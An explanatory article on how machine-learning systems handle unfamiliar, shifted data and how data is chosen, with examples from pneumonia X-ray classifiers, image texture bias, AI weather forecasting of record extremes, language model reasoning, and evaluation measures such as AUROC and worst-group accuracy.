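# How AI systems handle unfamiliar data and choose the data they need

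## Training data, unfamiliar inputs and the choice of data

A machine-learning system gets most of its behaviour from examples, not from rules written by a programmer. Its makers collect data, fit the system to it, and then use the system on new inputs. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, when it comes from a different source or population than the examples, though "different" needs careful definition. A large literature covers how systems behave on such inputs and how to detect them. Another covers how to choose data, such as which examples are worth an expert's time to label or which measurement to take next. Both bear on the practical problem of finding where a system falls short and getting the data that would help.

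In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them across three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random X-ray without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

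The mixture of hospitals was part of the explanation. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films, so ranking films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. A separate network could identify the hospital from the image for more than 99.9% of films from either place. Recognising the hospital therefore helped in training but not in Indiana. When the researchers resampled the training films so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test films.

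### Fitting a function to examples

Write x for a film and y for its label, 1 for pneumonia and 0 for none. Training starts from n labelled pairs and adjusts the internal numbers θ of a function f so as to minimise its average error:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is a loss, a penalty for a bad prediction. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that f assigns to the true label. When fitted with this loss, f approximates p(y|x), the probability of each label given the film. The training distribution is the probability distribution p(x, y) that developers assume the examples come from.

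Developers usually hold back some of the pairs and report the score on those. That score predicts later performance only if later films come from the same distribution. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that this assumption often fails in clinics, and that performance on new data can be arbitrarily poor if nothing is known about how they differ. Knowing what has changed helps a good deal.

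### The kinds of shift

The joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x)p(y|x) and p(y)p(x|y). A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the one in use, and the standard names indicate which factor has changed.

In **covariate shift**, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a new hospital's scanner may produce films with more contrast, but the correct reading of any given film is unchanged. The model can still get worse, because it may have trained on few films like the new ones. *CheXstray* (2022), which describes a monitoring system for medical imaging, lists software updates, new imaging protocols and changing patient demographics among the causes of such shifts.

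In **label shift**, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, pneumonia may become rarer but look the same on X-ray films. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common on films with pneumonia as on films without. By Bayes' rule, a film with that shadow has an 84% chance of showing pneumonia at Mount Sinai, where the pneumonia rate is 34.2%, but only about an 11% chance at the NIH, where the rate is 1.2%. A model that still gives 84% at the NIH is no longer calibrated, because its stated confidence doesn't match the share of its answers that are right. A calibrated model has a calibration slope of 1. Zech and colleagues found slopes as low as 0.047 when a model was trained at Mount Sinai and tested at the NIH, and as high as 10.4 for the reverse. The AUC does not reveal such errors because it depends only on the order of the scores. A calibrated model can also be useless to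 a doctor, as it would be if it gave every NIH film a 1.2% chance of showing pneumonia.

In **concept shift**, the label comes to mean something else, so the correct answer for the same input changes, and p(y|x) changes with it. Castro and colleagues give the example of health centres with different annotation policies. The shift can also happen over time. A model that predicts death from COVID-19 will make errors as treatment improves, because patients with the same image then have a better outlook. As the shadow example shows, p(y|x) also changes under label shift, but there the appearance of each disease, p(x|y), stays the same.

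In **semantic shift**, the model receives inputs from classes it was not trained to recognise, meaning that their labels y had a training probability of zero. If the classifier must choose one main finding from a list of nine lung and heart conditions, it has no correct answer for an X-ray of a broken rib. Terminology varies, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a widely used survey, treats "label shift" as another name for semantic shift.

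The remedy depends on the kind of shift. If the new rate of disease is known, developers can correct for label shift by weighting each training example by p_new(y)/p_train(y). For a change in annotation policy, Castro and colleagues see no clear solution short of relabelling. But moves between hospitals tend to involve several kinds of shift at once. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 63 years old and the NIH's 47. Indiana's labels came from hand annotation, and those at the other two sites came from two different text-reading programs. A fall in AUC does not by itself show which of these differences caused it.

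Studies have reached different conclusions about which kind of shift causes the loss of accuracy. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) examined tumour classifiers on tissue images from five hospitals and attributed most of the loss to changes in p(x), the distribution of inputs. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020) attributes it to concept shift. Over half of the diagnoses transferred well between chest X-ray collections while the rest varied widely, which would be odd if only the images had changed. The paper suggests reading a model's output as "NIH Pneumonia" rather than as pneumonia in general. Both could be right about their own data, since labels taken from radiologists' reports can vary more with local habits than labels for tumour tissue on a slide.

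### Unfamiliar to which model, and for what?

An unfamiliar input is one drawn from a distribution other than the training distribution. This definition is hard to apply because nobody has the training distribution, only a sample from it. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened small photographs step by step. Their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%, but no step marked the border between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They conclude that only the training data are unambiguously in distribution.

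A user mostly wants to know whether the answer is wrong, and that depends on the model. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct. Two networks trained on the same films will have different scopes, and neither scope has to match the training distribution. For example, a network may read an over-bright film correctly and misread an ordinary one.

Whether a change in the data matters also depends on the task. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that people define tasks, which are not inherent to the data. New lettering in the corner of an X-ray is irrelevant to detecting pneumonia, but it may be the best clue for a network meant to identify the hospital.

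Whether an input looks unfamiliar also depends on how it is recorded. Many detection methods treat an input as unfamiliar when its probability density is low. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this can fail even when the density is known perfectly. For example, a measurement x between 0 and 1 might have density 2x. The value 0.1 then has density 0.2 and looks rare beside 0.9, which has density 1.8. Recording z = x² instead loses no information, since x is the square root of z. But the density of z is 2x divided by the slope 2x, which is 1 everywhere, so the two measurements now look equally common. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change of scale can produce any ranking, so a density score always depends on a judgement about which representation is natural.

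Unfamiliar data is harder to define for models trained on much of the web. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) notes that most leading models that handle images and text together are closed, or open only in their parameters, so outsiders cannot check what was in the training data. These models also have no finite list of classes that a new object could fall outside. Researchers have mostly responded by changing the definition. *OODBench* counts objects as unfamiliar if training covered their meaning weakly, such as those incidental to a scene or in an unusual form. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that for CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to captions, researchers now count an image as unfamiliar if it fits none of the class names the user has supplied, regardless of what CLIP was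 trained on.

Controlling the training data is a cleaner but narrower approach. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small language model from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no misspellings, then adds typing errors in measured amounts. This restores the original definition, but only for a toy model. For a deployed chatbot, even the target distribution is hard to define. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts the user's goals, the course of the interaction and the scoring rule as part of the distribution, and some of these depend on what the model has just done.

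### Uncertainty that data can remove

Entropy measures uncertainty, usually in bits. For a quantity Y it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47, and a two-headed coin has none.

Put a fair coin and a two-headed coin in a bag and draw one, C, without looking. The first toss Y comes up heads with probability 0.75, so H(Y) is 0.81 bits. Someone who knew which coin it was would still face 1 bit of uncertainty in half the cases and none in the other half, which averages 0.5 bits and is written H(Y|C). The difference is the mutual information between coin and toss:

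I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C) = 0.31 bits

On the standard account, the 0.5 bits are irreducible (or aleatoric) uncertainty, which remains however much data one gathers. The 0.31 bits are reducible (or epistemic) uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which coin is being tossed. They are also the toss's information gain, the amount by which it is expected to reduce uncertainty about the coin. That uncertainty starts at 1 bit and falls to 0 after a tail or 0.92 after a head, for an expected value of 0.69. A particular result can still make prediction harder. After a tail the coin must be fair, so uncertainty about the next toss rises to a full bit.

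The distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less firm than the arithmetic suggests. *JUCAL* (2026) observes that measuring another feature can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty. For example, a smudged film may remain ambiguous no matter how many other films one collects, but a blood test may still settle the case.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which all of the uncertainty is reducible by the mutual-information measure, yet no amount of further training data of the same sort reduces it. Suppose every training example has x = 0 and a label set by a fair coin toss, while a hidden bit, also set by a fair toss, fixes the label at x = 1. One example at x = 1 removes the whole bit of uncertainty about the label there, but a million more examples at x = 0 remove none of it. In the hospital, the hidden bit might be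 whether radiologists at the new site count a certain faint shadow as pneumonia, which the old site's archive cannot settle, however large it is.

Young concludes that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on the kinds of data one can collect. More of the same data reduces some uncertainty, but some can be reduced only with different data, and a single number for "epistemic uncertainty" does not distinguish the two. Calibration checks do not help, because a model that answers 50% at x = 1 is perfectly calibrated. The example is extreme, and Young shows that any overlap between the training data and the new cases lessens the problem, though slowly. If one training film in ten thousand comes from the new hospital, a thousand films will probably include none from there.

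### Four decisions in choosing data

Choosing data, whether by a person or a program, requires a purpose, a pool of candidates, a selection rule and a stopping point.

The purpose determines the target, which is the task, inputs or question the data is needed for. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that reasoning should start from the final decision and its loss. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best action available given current beliefs, which is the variance for squared error and the entropy for logarithmic loss. A hospital worried about missed cases and one worried about needless treatment could therefore rank the same unlabelled films differently and both be correct.

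The candidate pool is the set of data, sources or actions to choose from. Young's example is mainly about the pool, because no selection method will help if the pool holds only films from the old hospital. The selection rule scores the candidates and determines which to take. It may use information gain, similarity to the target or a random draw. The textbook stopping rule is to continue while the expected fall in loss from the next item exceeds its cost, though in practice the budget often runs out first.

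Three kinds of system could be used to improve the pneumonia classifier at its new hospital. A fixed pipeline is a script that sends a thousand random films to a radiologist and retrains the classifier on the labels. An active learner repeatedly picks the films whose labels look most useful given the classifier's current predictions. A research agent is a language model that is given a goal in words and can search, write code and run experiments.

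| Decision | Fixed pipeline | Active learner | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | People set it | People set it | People state it; the agent fills in what they left vague |
| Candidate pool | People supply last year's films | People supply last year's films | The agent looks for sources within its permissions |
| Selection rule | People specify a random draw | People write the formula; the model's predictions determine the picks | The agent chooses or writes a rule |
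| When to stop | After a thousand films | When the labelling budget is spent | The agent decides, within a spending limit |

A system's autonomy in choosing data depends much more on which of these decisions it makes than on how sophisticated its calculations are. An active learner cannot request a film from outside its pool, however good its formula is. The agent can, which gives it a way out of Young's trap but also lets it pull in data that nobody meant it to use. The agent also has some control over the purpose. If it is told to "make the classifier work at the new hospital", it has to turn that instruction into a measure it can improve, and in doing so it may decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed pneumonia. Whether a system could work out for itself which considerations are relevant to such a choice is a version of what philosophers call the frame problem.

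## What a trained model does with an input unlike its training data

A trained network computes an output for any input in the right format. A pneumonia classifier will return a probability for a cat photograph cropped to the size of an X-ray film. That probability depends on the function the network learned, which the training examples only partly determine.

### Many functions fit the same examples

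Suppose a model has two training examples, y = 0 at x = 0 and y = 1 at x = 1. Every function of the form

f(x) = x + c·x(x − 1)

fits both exactly, whatever the value of c, because the second term is zero at both points. At x = 3 the prediction is 3 + 6c, which could be anything. With c = 0 the function is a straight line and predicts 3. With c = 1 it is x² and predicts 9. The examples cannot settle which is right.

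Large networks have the same problem, which researchers call underspecification. Inductive bias is whatever makes training arrive at one function that fits the data rather than another. The network's design, the starting values of its parameters and any penalty on complexity all contribute to this bias. The trained network often relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with it, like the hospital in the pneumonia study.

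A model can learn a shortcut even when better information is available. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) imaged slices of prostate tissue in infrared at ten wavelengths, then stained the same slices with the dye that pathologists normally use. They trained a standard image network on each set to recognise tumours. On new patients, the network trained on stained images was right 83.9% of the time, and the one trained on infrared images was right 76.4% of the time. Yet the infrared images held enough information to do better, since accuracy rose to 83.2% when the researchers computed artificial stained images from them and trained on those.

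To find out what the infrared network used, Oh and colleagues removed all spatial detail from the images and retrained it on one average spectrum per image. Accuracy fell by less than 0.5%, whereas doing the same with the stained images reduced accuracy by more than 20%. The infrared network had relied on the tissue's overall chemistry and learned almost nothing useful from the arrangement of its cells. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards simple functions, which suited the spectra too well.

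For photographs, the best-known shortcut is texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) tested convolutional networks trained on a large collection of labelled web photographs. These networks build up their analysis of an image from small patches. The test images combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People almost always went by shape. The networks favoured texture in 57.1% to 82.8% of cases, depending on their design, according to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023).

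In 2026 Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a broader test in the journal *iScience*. They compared people with more than 200 networks of very different designs on 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some images were plain black silhouettes, and some were patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline, according to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* from the German news agency dpa-AFX. Others repeated a small object across the whole picture, which kept the details but destroyed the overall shape. No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and people did better than the networks whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. In a follow-up, they filled outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most networks failed, giving answers such as "crossword puzzle"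 or "chain mail" for a cat or a butterfly.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects to tests that set two cues against each other. A network may prefer texture in such a test because the texture is more conspicuous, yet rely heavily on shape in ordinary photographs. The paper proposes removing one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy falls. Its objection applies to the outlines filled with crosses but much less to the plain silhouettes, which contain no competing texture. But silhouettes are less familiar to a network trained on photographs than to a person who has grown up with cartoons and road signs, so some of the gap may come from experience.

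The cause is also in dispute. Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that the texture bias of convolutional networks comes from their architecture and that more data will not remove it. The *iScience* result suggests that convolution is not the whole explanation, since none of the many designs tested matched people throughout. Networks trained on images and text together came closer to people in that test, but lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or had to be judged alone. Networks are not worse at seeing in general, since several recent models matched or exceeded human accuracy in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*.

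### Confidence can grow with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of classifier becomes more confident on inputs far from its training data. These classifiers are built from ReLUs, units that add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not.

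Start from an input x₀ and move away in a fixed direction d, so that the input at distance t is x₀ + t·d. Each total in the first layer is a straight-line function of t, so it crosses zero at most once. After the last crossing, every unit in that layer either stays off or passes on a straight-line function. The second layer then receives straight-line inputs, and at some greater distance its units stop switching too. Repeating the argument for each layer shows that, far enough out, the score for class k is

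z_k(t) = a_k + b_k·t

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. For two classes this gives

p₁(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂)t]))

If the intercepts are equal and the slopes are 2 and 1, the probability of the first class is 0.5 at distance 0, 0.731 at distance 1, 0.993 at distance 5 and 0.99995 at distance 10. It rises this way whether or not the first class is correct. Unless the highest slopes are tied, the probability of one class approaches 1 as distance grows, and Hein and colleagues show that this happens in almost every direction for typical networks.

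The theorem describes inputs very far from the training data, and many real inputs cannot be that far away. Pixel values, for example, have a maximum, so if you keep brightening a photograph, it eventually turns white and stops changing. The result also depends on the type of unit in the network. Hein and colleagues show that a network whose units respond only near stored points gives every class almost the same probability far from the data.

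A model can still give wrong answers with high confidence when its inputs are bounded. Some researchers have proposed using machine learning to look for life in samples from other planets, after classifiers separated biological from non-biological samples on Earth with nearly 98% accuracy. *Can AI Detect Life?* (Gupta and Adami, 2026) tested the idea in Avida, a simulated world in which small computer programs copy themselves. Avida is useful for this test because an earlier exhaustive search had found all 36,171 self-copying programs among the 5.4 trillion possible programs of nine instructions.

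Gupta and Adami trained a network on equal numbers of self-copying programs and random programs that could not copy themselves. It classified 99.97% of held-out programs correctly. They then took a starting program and changed one instruction at a time, keeping only changes that raised the network's confidence that the program could copy itself. Within 150 queries, the average confidence reached 100% to four decimal places. None of the 1,560 runs ended at a program that could copy itself, and most stopped three or four instructions away from one that could. Other kinds of classifier were also vulnerable, though random forests, which combine many decision trees, were slightly less so.

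The experiment shows that a search can easily find such false positives, but not how often they would occur without one. Before the search began, the network gave random programs an average confidence of 0.0000, and rocks on Mars are not expected to have been optimised to fool a classifier. However, programs that repeated one instruction nine times started at an average of 0.14. Random sampling would almost never have included such programs in the training data. Gupta and Adami say that their results only suggest a weakness in the proposed instruments, which would analyse mass spectra rather than sequences of instructions.

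Ordinary errors could be a bigger problem than optimised ones. The network wrongly accepted 2 of the 3,618 non-copying programs in its test set. If the same error rate held for all 5.4 trillion programs, it would accept about three billion that cannot copy themselves and at most 36,171 that can. This is an extreme label shift, because half the training programs could copy themselves, compared with about one in 150 million overall.

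### Falling back on a typical answer

*Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite tendency. Across eight datasets, networks' predictions often moved towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. These inputs included corrupted photographs, and drawings of objects the networks had been trained on as photographs. The constant was close to the best prediction possible from the training labels alone, which is the average label for squared error and the share of each class for logarithmic loss. A pneumonia classifier trained at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the training X-rays showed pneumonia, would drift towards predicting a 34.2% chance of pneumonia as X-rays became less familiar.

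A network combines signals from its input with constants learned in training. According to one explanation, unfamiliar images tend to match the network's learned patterns less well, so the signals shrink as they pass through the layers. The constants then dominate the output, and because training fitted them to all the examples, the output is close to the typical answer.

A simplified classifier can show both this behaviour and the growth of confidence. Let its score for pneumonia be

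z = −0.65 + 2s

where s is the strength of the signal from the film and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With no signal, the probability is the training rate of 34%. An ordinary film with s = 1 gets 79%. If blur reduces s to 0.2, the probability falls to 44%, and if some change raises s to 3, it climbs to 99.5%.

A network's response to an unfamiliar input depends on how the change affects the features the network uses, and distance from the training data is a poor guide to that. Noise, blur and missing detail tend to weaken those features, which favours the typical answer. Confidence grows when an input is scaled up or when a search has tuned it to produce a strong response. A cat filled with crosses may also produce high confidence, since its texture is a strong signal for the wrong class. Hein's finding is a theorem about the far limit, while Kang's is a tendency observed for shifts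 that mostly stay well short of it, so the two are compatible.

A typical answer can still be unsafe. If the Mount Sinai classifier fell back to 34.2% on a film from the NIH, it would overstate the average risk there almost thirtyfold. A doctor also couldn't tell from this number whether the film was ambiguous or the network had failed to recognise anything in it.

### The test of record-breaking weather

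Record-breaking weather is a large natural experiment on whether forecasting models fall back on what is typical. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. For each place and calendar month, the researchers identified the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds between 1979 and 2017, then looked for later readings that exceeded these extremes. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, counting each grid cell and time separately.

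The AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES across all weather, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time, with its largest advantage in forecasts a few days ahead. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if forecasts for each place had a soft cap near the maximum in the training data. Zhang and colleagues took this as strong evidence of a structural problem with extrapolation. They argue that physics models have no such cap because their equations still apply in conditions that nobody has recorded.

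Two replies appeared in October 2026. Both start from the fact that these AI models give a single forecast, which estimates the mean of the possible outcomes because the models were trained on squared error. HRES instead calculates one physically possible future, which may turn out too high or too low. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues conclude in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) that the AI models underpredict extremes because of what they were trained to predict, and that this need not be a defect.

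The other reply, *Beyond the record* by Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), adds that even a perfect forecast of the mean will look worse as records become more extreme. Suppose that tomorrow's possible temperatures average 38°C, so the ideal forecast of the mean is 38°C, and that the local record is 40°C. If the temperature reaches 41°C, it beats the record by one degree and the forecast is three degrees too low. If it reaches 43°C, it beats the record by three degrees and the forecast is five degrees too low. The error grows with the margin even though no forecast of the mean could have been better. Selecting days because they turned out to be extreme guarantees a pattern like this.

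To avoid the selection problem, Zhang and colleagues also compared accuracy in cases where both the AI model and HRES had forecast a record, and HRES was still more accurate. That strengthens their ranking of the models but does not establish the cap, because it still compares a mean with a single possible future. They also expected AI models that forecast a range of outcomes to have similar trouble, since those learn from the same history, and this could be tested directly.

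Wessel and colleagues tested forecasts of record heat over land in 2022, comparing two AI weather systems with the European Centre's ensemble, which runs a physics model many times from slightly different starting conditions. At three days ahead, the AI systems' Brier scores, which measure the squared error of forecast probabilities, were 21% and 24% better for records than the physics ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every run in the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, the better AI system. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but its Brier scores were still worse than those of the AI systems.

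Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI systems on heat, cold and wind. In forecasts two days ahead, all four beat the physics ensemble on heat records, by 18% to 34% on a score that combines probability and severity. For wind, three did better by 16% to 19%, but a lightweight model, GenCast-mini, did 29% worse. The heat advantage grew for thresholds well beyond the old records, but the evidence for this is limited because only 28 readings exceeded the most extreme threshold and the improvement came mostly from fewer false alarms on other days.

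The results also depend on the reference data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the older single-forecast models, all three AI models beat HRES on temperature records if judged against ERA5, but lost to it if judged against the European Centre's own operational data. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either reference. The replies undermine the claim that AI models in general cannot forecast beyond past records, most clearly for heat. Zhang and colleagues' warning still applies to anyone who treats a mean forecast as the worst case.

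None of these studies isolates the reversion that Kang and colleagues described, in which a model loses the information in an input because the input is unfamiliar. A mean forecast still reflects the day's conditions, and it is muted because the future is uncertain, which also happens on familiar inputs. A record-breaking outcome also does not necessarily come from an unfamiliar input. The weather two days before may have been ordinary, and a temperature that is new for one place may be common in another place the model has learned from.

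### Do language models go beyond their training data?

Language models also have typical answers, but these depend on later stages of training. Developers first train a model to predict text and then fine-tune it, often on questions paired with good answers. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when some of those examples involve facts that the model did not learn in the first stage. Since the model cannot recall these facts, it can reduce its error on the examples by learning what sort of answer usually accompanies questions of that kind.

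Researchers changed the answers attached to unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, and the models' responses to other unfamiliar questions shifted in the same direction. If the examples give precise dates for obscure people, the model learns to supply a plausible date when it hasn't learned the real one. If they say "I don't know", it learns to give that answer instead. Developers can therefore partly choose the answer a language model falls back on.

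Small changes to familiar questions can also lower a model's accuracy. *At the Edge of Understanding* added single-character typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of the open model Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its written reasoning suggested that it had noticed the typos. The web is full of typos, so the models' accuracy cannot have fallen simply because they had never seen any.

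The larger dispute is about chain-of-thought reasoning, the intermediate steps that many models write out before answering. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that it works by reproducing patterns from training and fails outside them. They trained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what the models had seen. The tasks were operations on strings of letters, such as moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet or rotating the string, and the training examples showed the steps. The models were perfect on sequences of operations they had seen in training, but their accuracy fell almost to zero on new combinations of the same operations, where they often wrote fluent steps that led to a wrong answer. A little training on the new combinations restored their accuracy.

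This is good evidence that learning to write out steps does not by itself teach a model to recombine them, but it is weak evidence about large models, which are trained on a vast range of procedures. When a model is trained on only two or three operations, memorising their combinations works as well as learning a general rule, so, as with the line and the parabola, training does little to favour the general rule.

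Mathematical results from 2026 count strongly against the general claim. In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time to solve. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an Anthropic model found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026).

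These problems were unfamiliar because no training document could have contained their solutions. The first was also unfamiliar in a stronger way, because a model that fell back on the typical view in its training data would have assumed the hypothesis was true. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version of it.

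The training data probably contained the parts of these proofs. The mathematical literature is full of definitions, earlier algorithms and standard methods of proof, and models are trained heavily on mathematics. If so, the proofs combine known parts in new ways, which the small models could not do. They are weaker evidence of how models handle tasks whose basic rules are new, such as the unexplained games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so they cannot measure how much the proofs differed from it.

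The two kinds of evidence also measure different things. Zhao and colleagues counted how often a model's answer was right, whereas solving an open problem takes only one correct proof, which a computer can check. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. With a reliable checker, that could be enough to settle a famous conjecture. The same method would be useless to a doctor with one unfamiliar X-ray and no way to check the answer.

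## How to test whether a model copes with unfamiliar data

As the pneumonia networks showed, a model's score on randomly held-back examples is a poor predictor of how well it will work at a new hospital. In a better test, the tester identifies how the data is expected to change in use and holds out whole groups that differ in that way. The tester then chooses a measure that fits the use, reports the worst group's result alongside the average, and compares the model with one trained on data from the new setting.

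### Naming the shift and holding out groups

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the conditions of a test are part of the claim the test supports. Developers of self-driving cars already specify the places, roads, weather and traffic in which a car is meant to operate, and they need more evidence before they extend the claim to other conditions. Similarly, "the model reads chest X-rays" is too vague to test until it specifies which patients and hospitals it covers, as in "the model reads adults' films from hospitals that supplied no training data".

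The shift being tested determines which examples must stay together when the data is split into training and test sets. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets split in this way. Its tumour classifiers are trained on tissue slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another, and its wildlife classifiers are tested on photographs from cameras that supplied no training images. The satellite images in the test set come from later years than those in the training set.

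The choice of group can change the result a good deal. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) trained models to tell functions with a security flaw from their repaired versions. One model got both versions right in 39.5% of held-out pairs from the training distribution. That fell to 22.5% for unfamiliar kinds of repair, 19.8% for flaws disclosed in a later year and 18.9% for software projects absent from training.

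Independent guesses would get 25% of pairs right, but a model can score below that without doing worse than guessing on single functions. For example, a model that gives both versions the same answer gets half the functions right but no pairs. Accuracy on single functions was 57.4% for the later year and 51.7% for the new projects. The random test would therefore have misled a company planning to scan unfamiliar projects, and the later-year test would have misled it somewhat too.

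Real groups usually differ in several ways at once. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a paper on models that predict how road users will move, tries to isolate one difference by re-splitting an existing dataset. One function describes each scene by a chosen property, and another uses that description to decide which scenes to withhold. The format and quality of the data stay fixed, so the paper treats the chosen property as the only thing that varies. That is a little optimistic, because scene properties are correlated. For example, a tester who withheld the most crowded scenes would probably also be withholding those with the slowest traffic.

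### What AUROC hides

The AUC reported for the pneumonia networks, also called AUROC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random false one. A classifier gives each case a score and flags those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold.

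AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide how well a detector works at the threshold someone uses. Suppose two detectors each score 100 human texts and 100 machine-written texts, with higher scores meaning "more likely machine-written". Detector A scores five human texts above every machine text, and detector B scores five machine texts below every human text. Both order everything else correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.95. But if a school will tolerate only one false alarm per 100 human texts, A catches no machine texts and B catches 95.

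In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found large differences of this kind. They trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, to detect machine-written text using MAGE, a collection that covers ten kinds of writing and 27 text generators. They then held out each kind of writing in turn, training on the other nine and testing on the one left out. The last row of the table comes from a harder test, in which they trained a detector on one collection, MIRAGE, and tested it on another, FAID.

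| Test | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE, familiar kinds of writing | 0.982 | 80.1% |
| MAGE, average of ten held-out kinds | 0.934 | 58.8% |
| Held-out scientific writing | 0.953 | 72.0% |
| Held-out stories | 0.971 | 55.2% |
| Held-out news | 0.825 | 27.4% |
| Trained on MIRAGE, tested on FAID | 0.920 | 4.2% |

Stories have a higher AUROC than scientific writing but a much lower detection rate. The AUROC of the detector trained on MIRAGE looks respectable, but the detector misses almost all machine-written text at a false-alarm rate a school might accept. Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high. At that rate, if 50 of 1,000 essays are machine-written and the detector catches 58.8% of them, it flags about 29 of those and 10 written by people, so about a quarter of the flagged essays are false alarms.

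These detection rates also apply only if the user can find the threshold that gives 1% false alarms on the new kind of writing. On the held-out kinds, the detector gave 60.4% of human texts at least a 95% probability of being machine-written, so a user with a 95% threshold would wrongly flag most human texts. AUROC can still be high because many machine texts scored even higher.

### The worst group and a fair comparison

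An average can similarly hide a group on which a model fails. Suppose a hospital tests two models on 900 ordinary films and 100 films taken at the bedside with a portable machine.

| Model | Ordinary films | Bedside films | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% right | 60% right | 91.5% |
| B | 92% right | 85% right | 91.3% |

Model A has the better average, but in intensive care, where most films are taken at the bedside, it would make more than twice as many errors as Model B. In a real case reported by Koh and colleagues, a model that classified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

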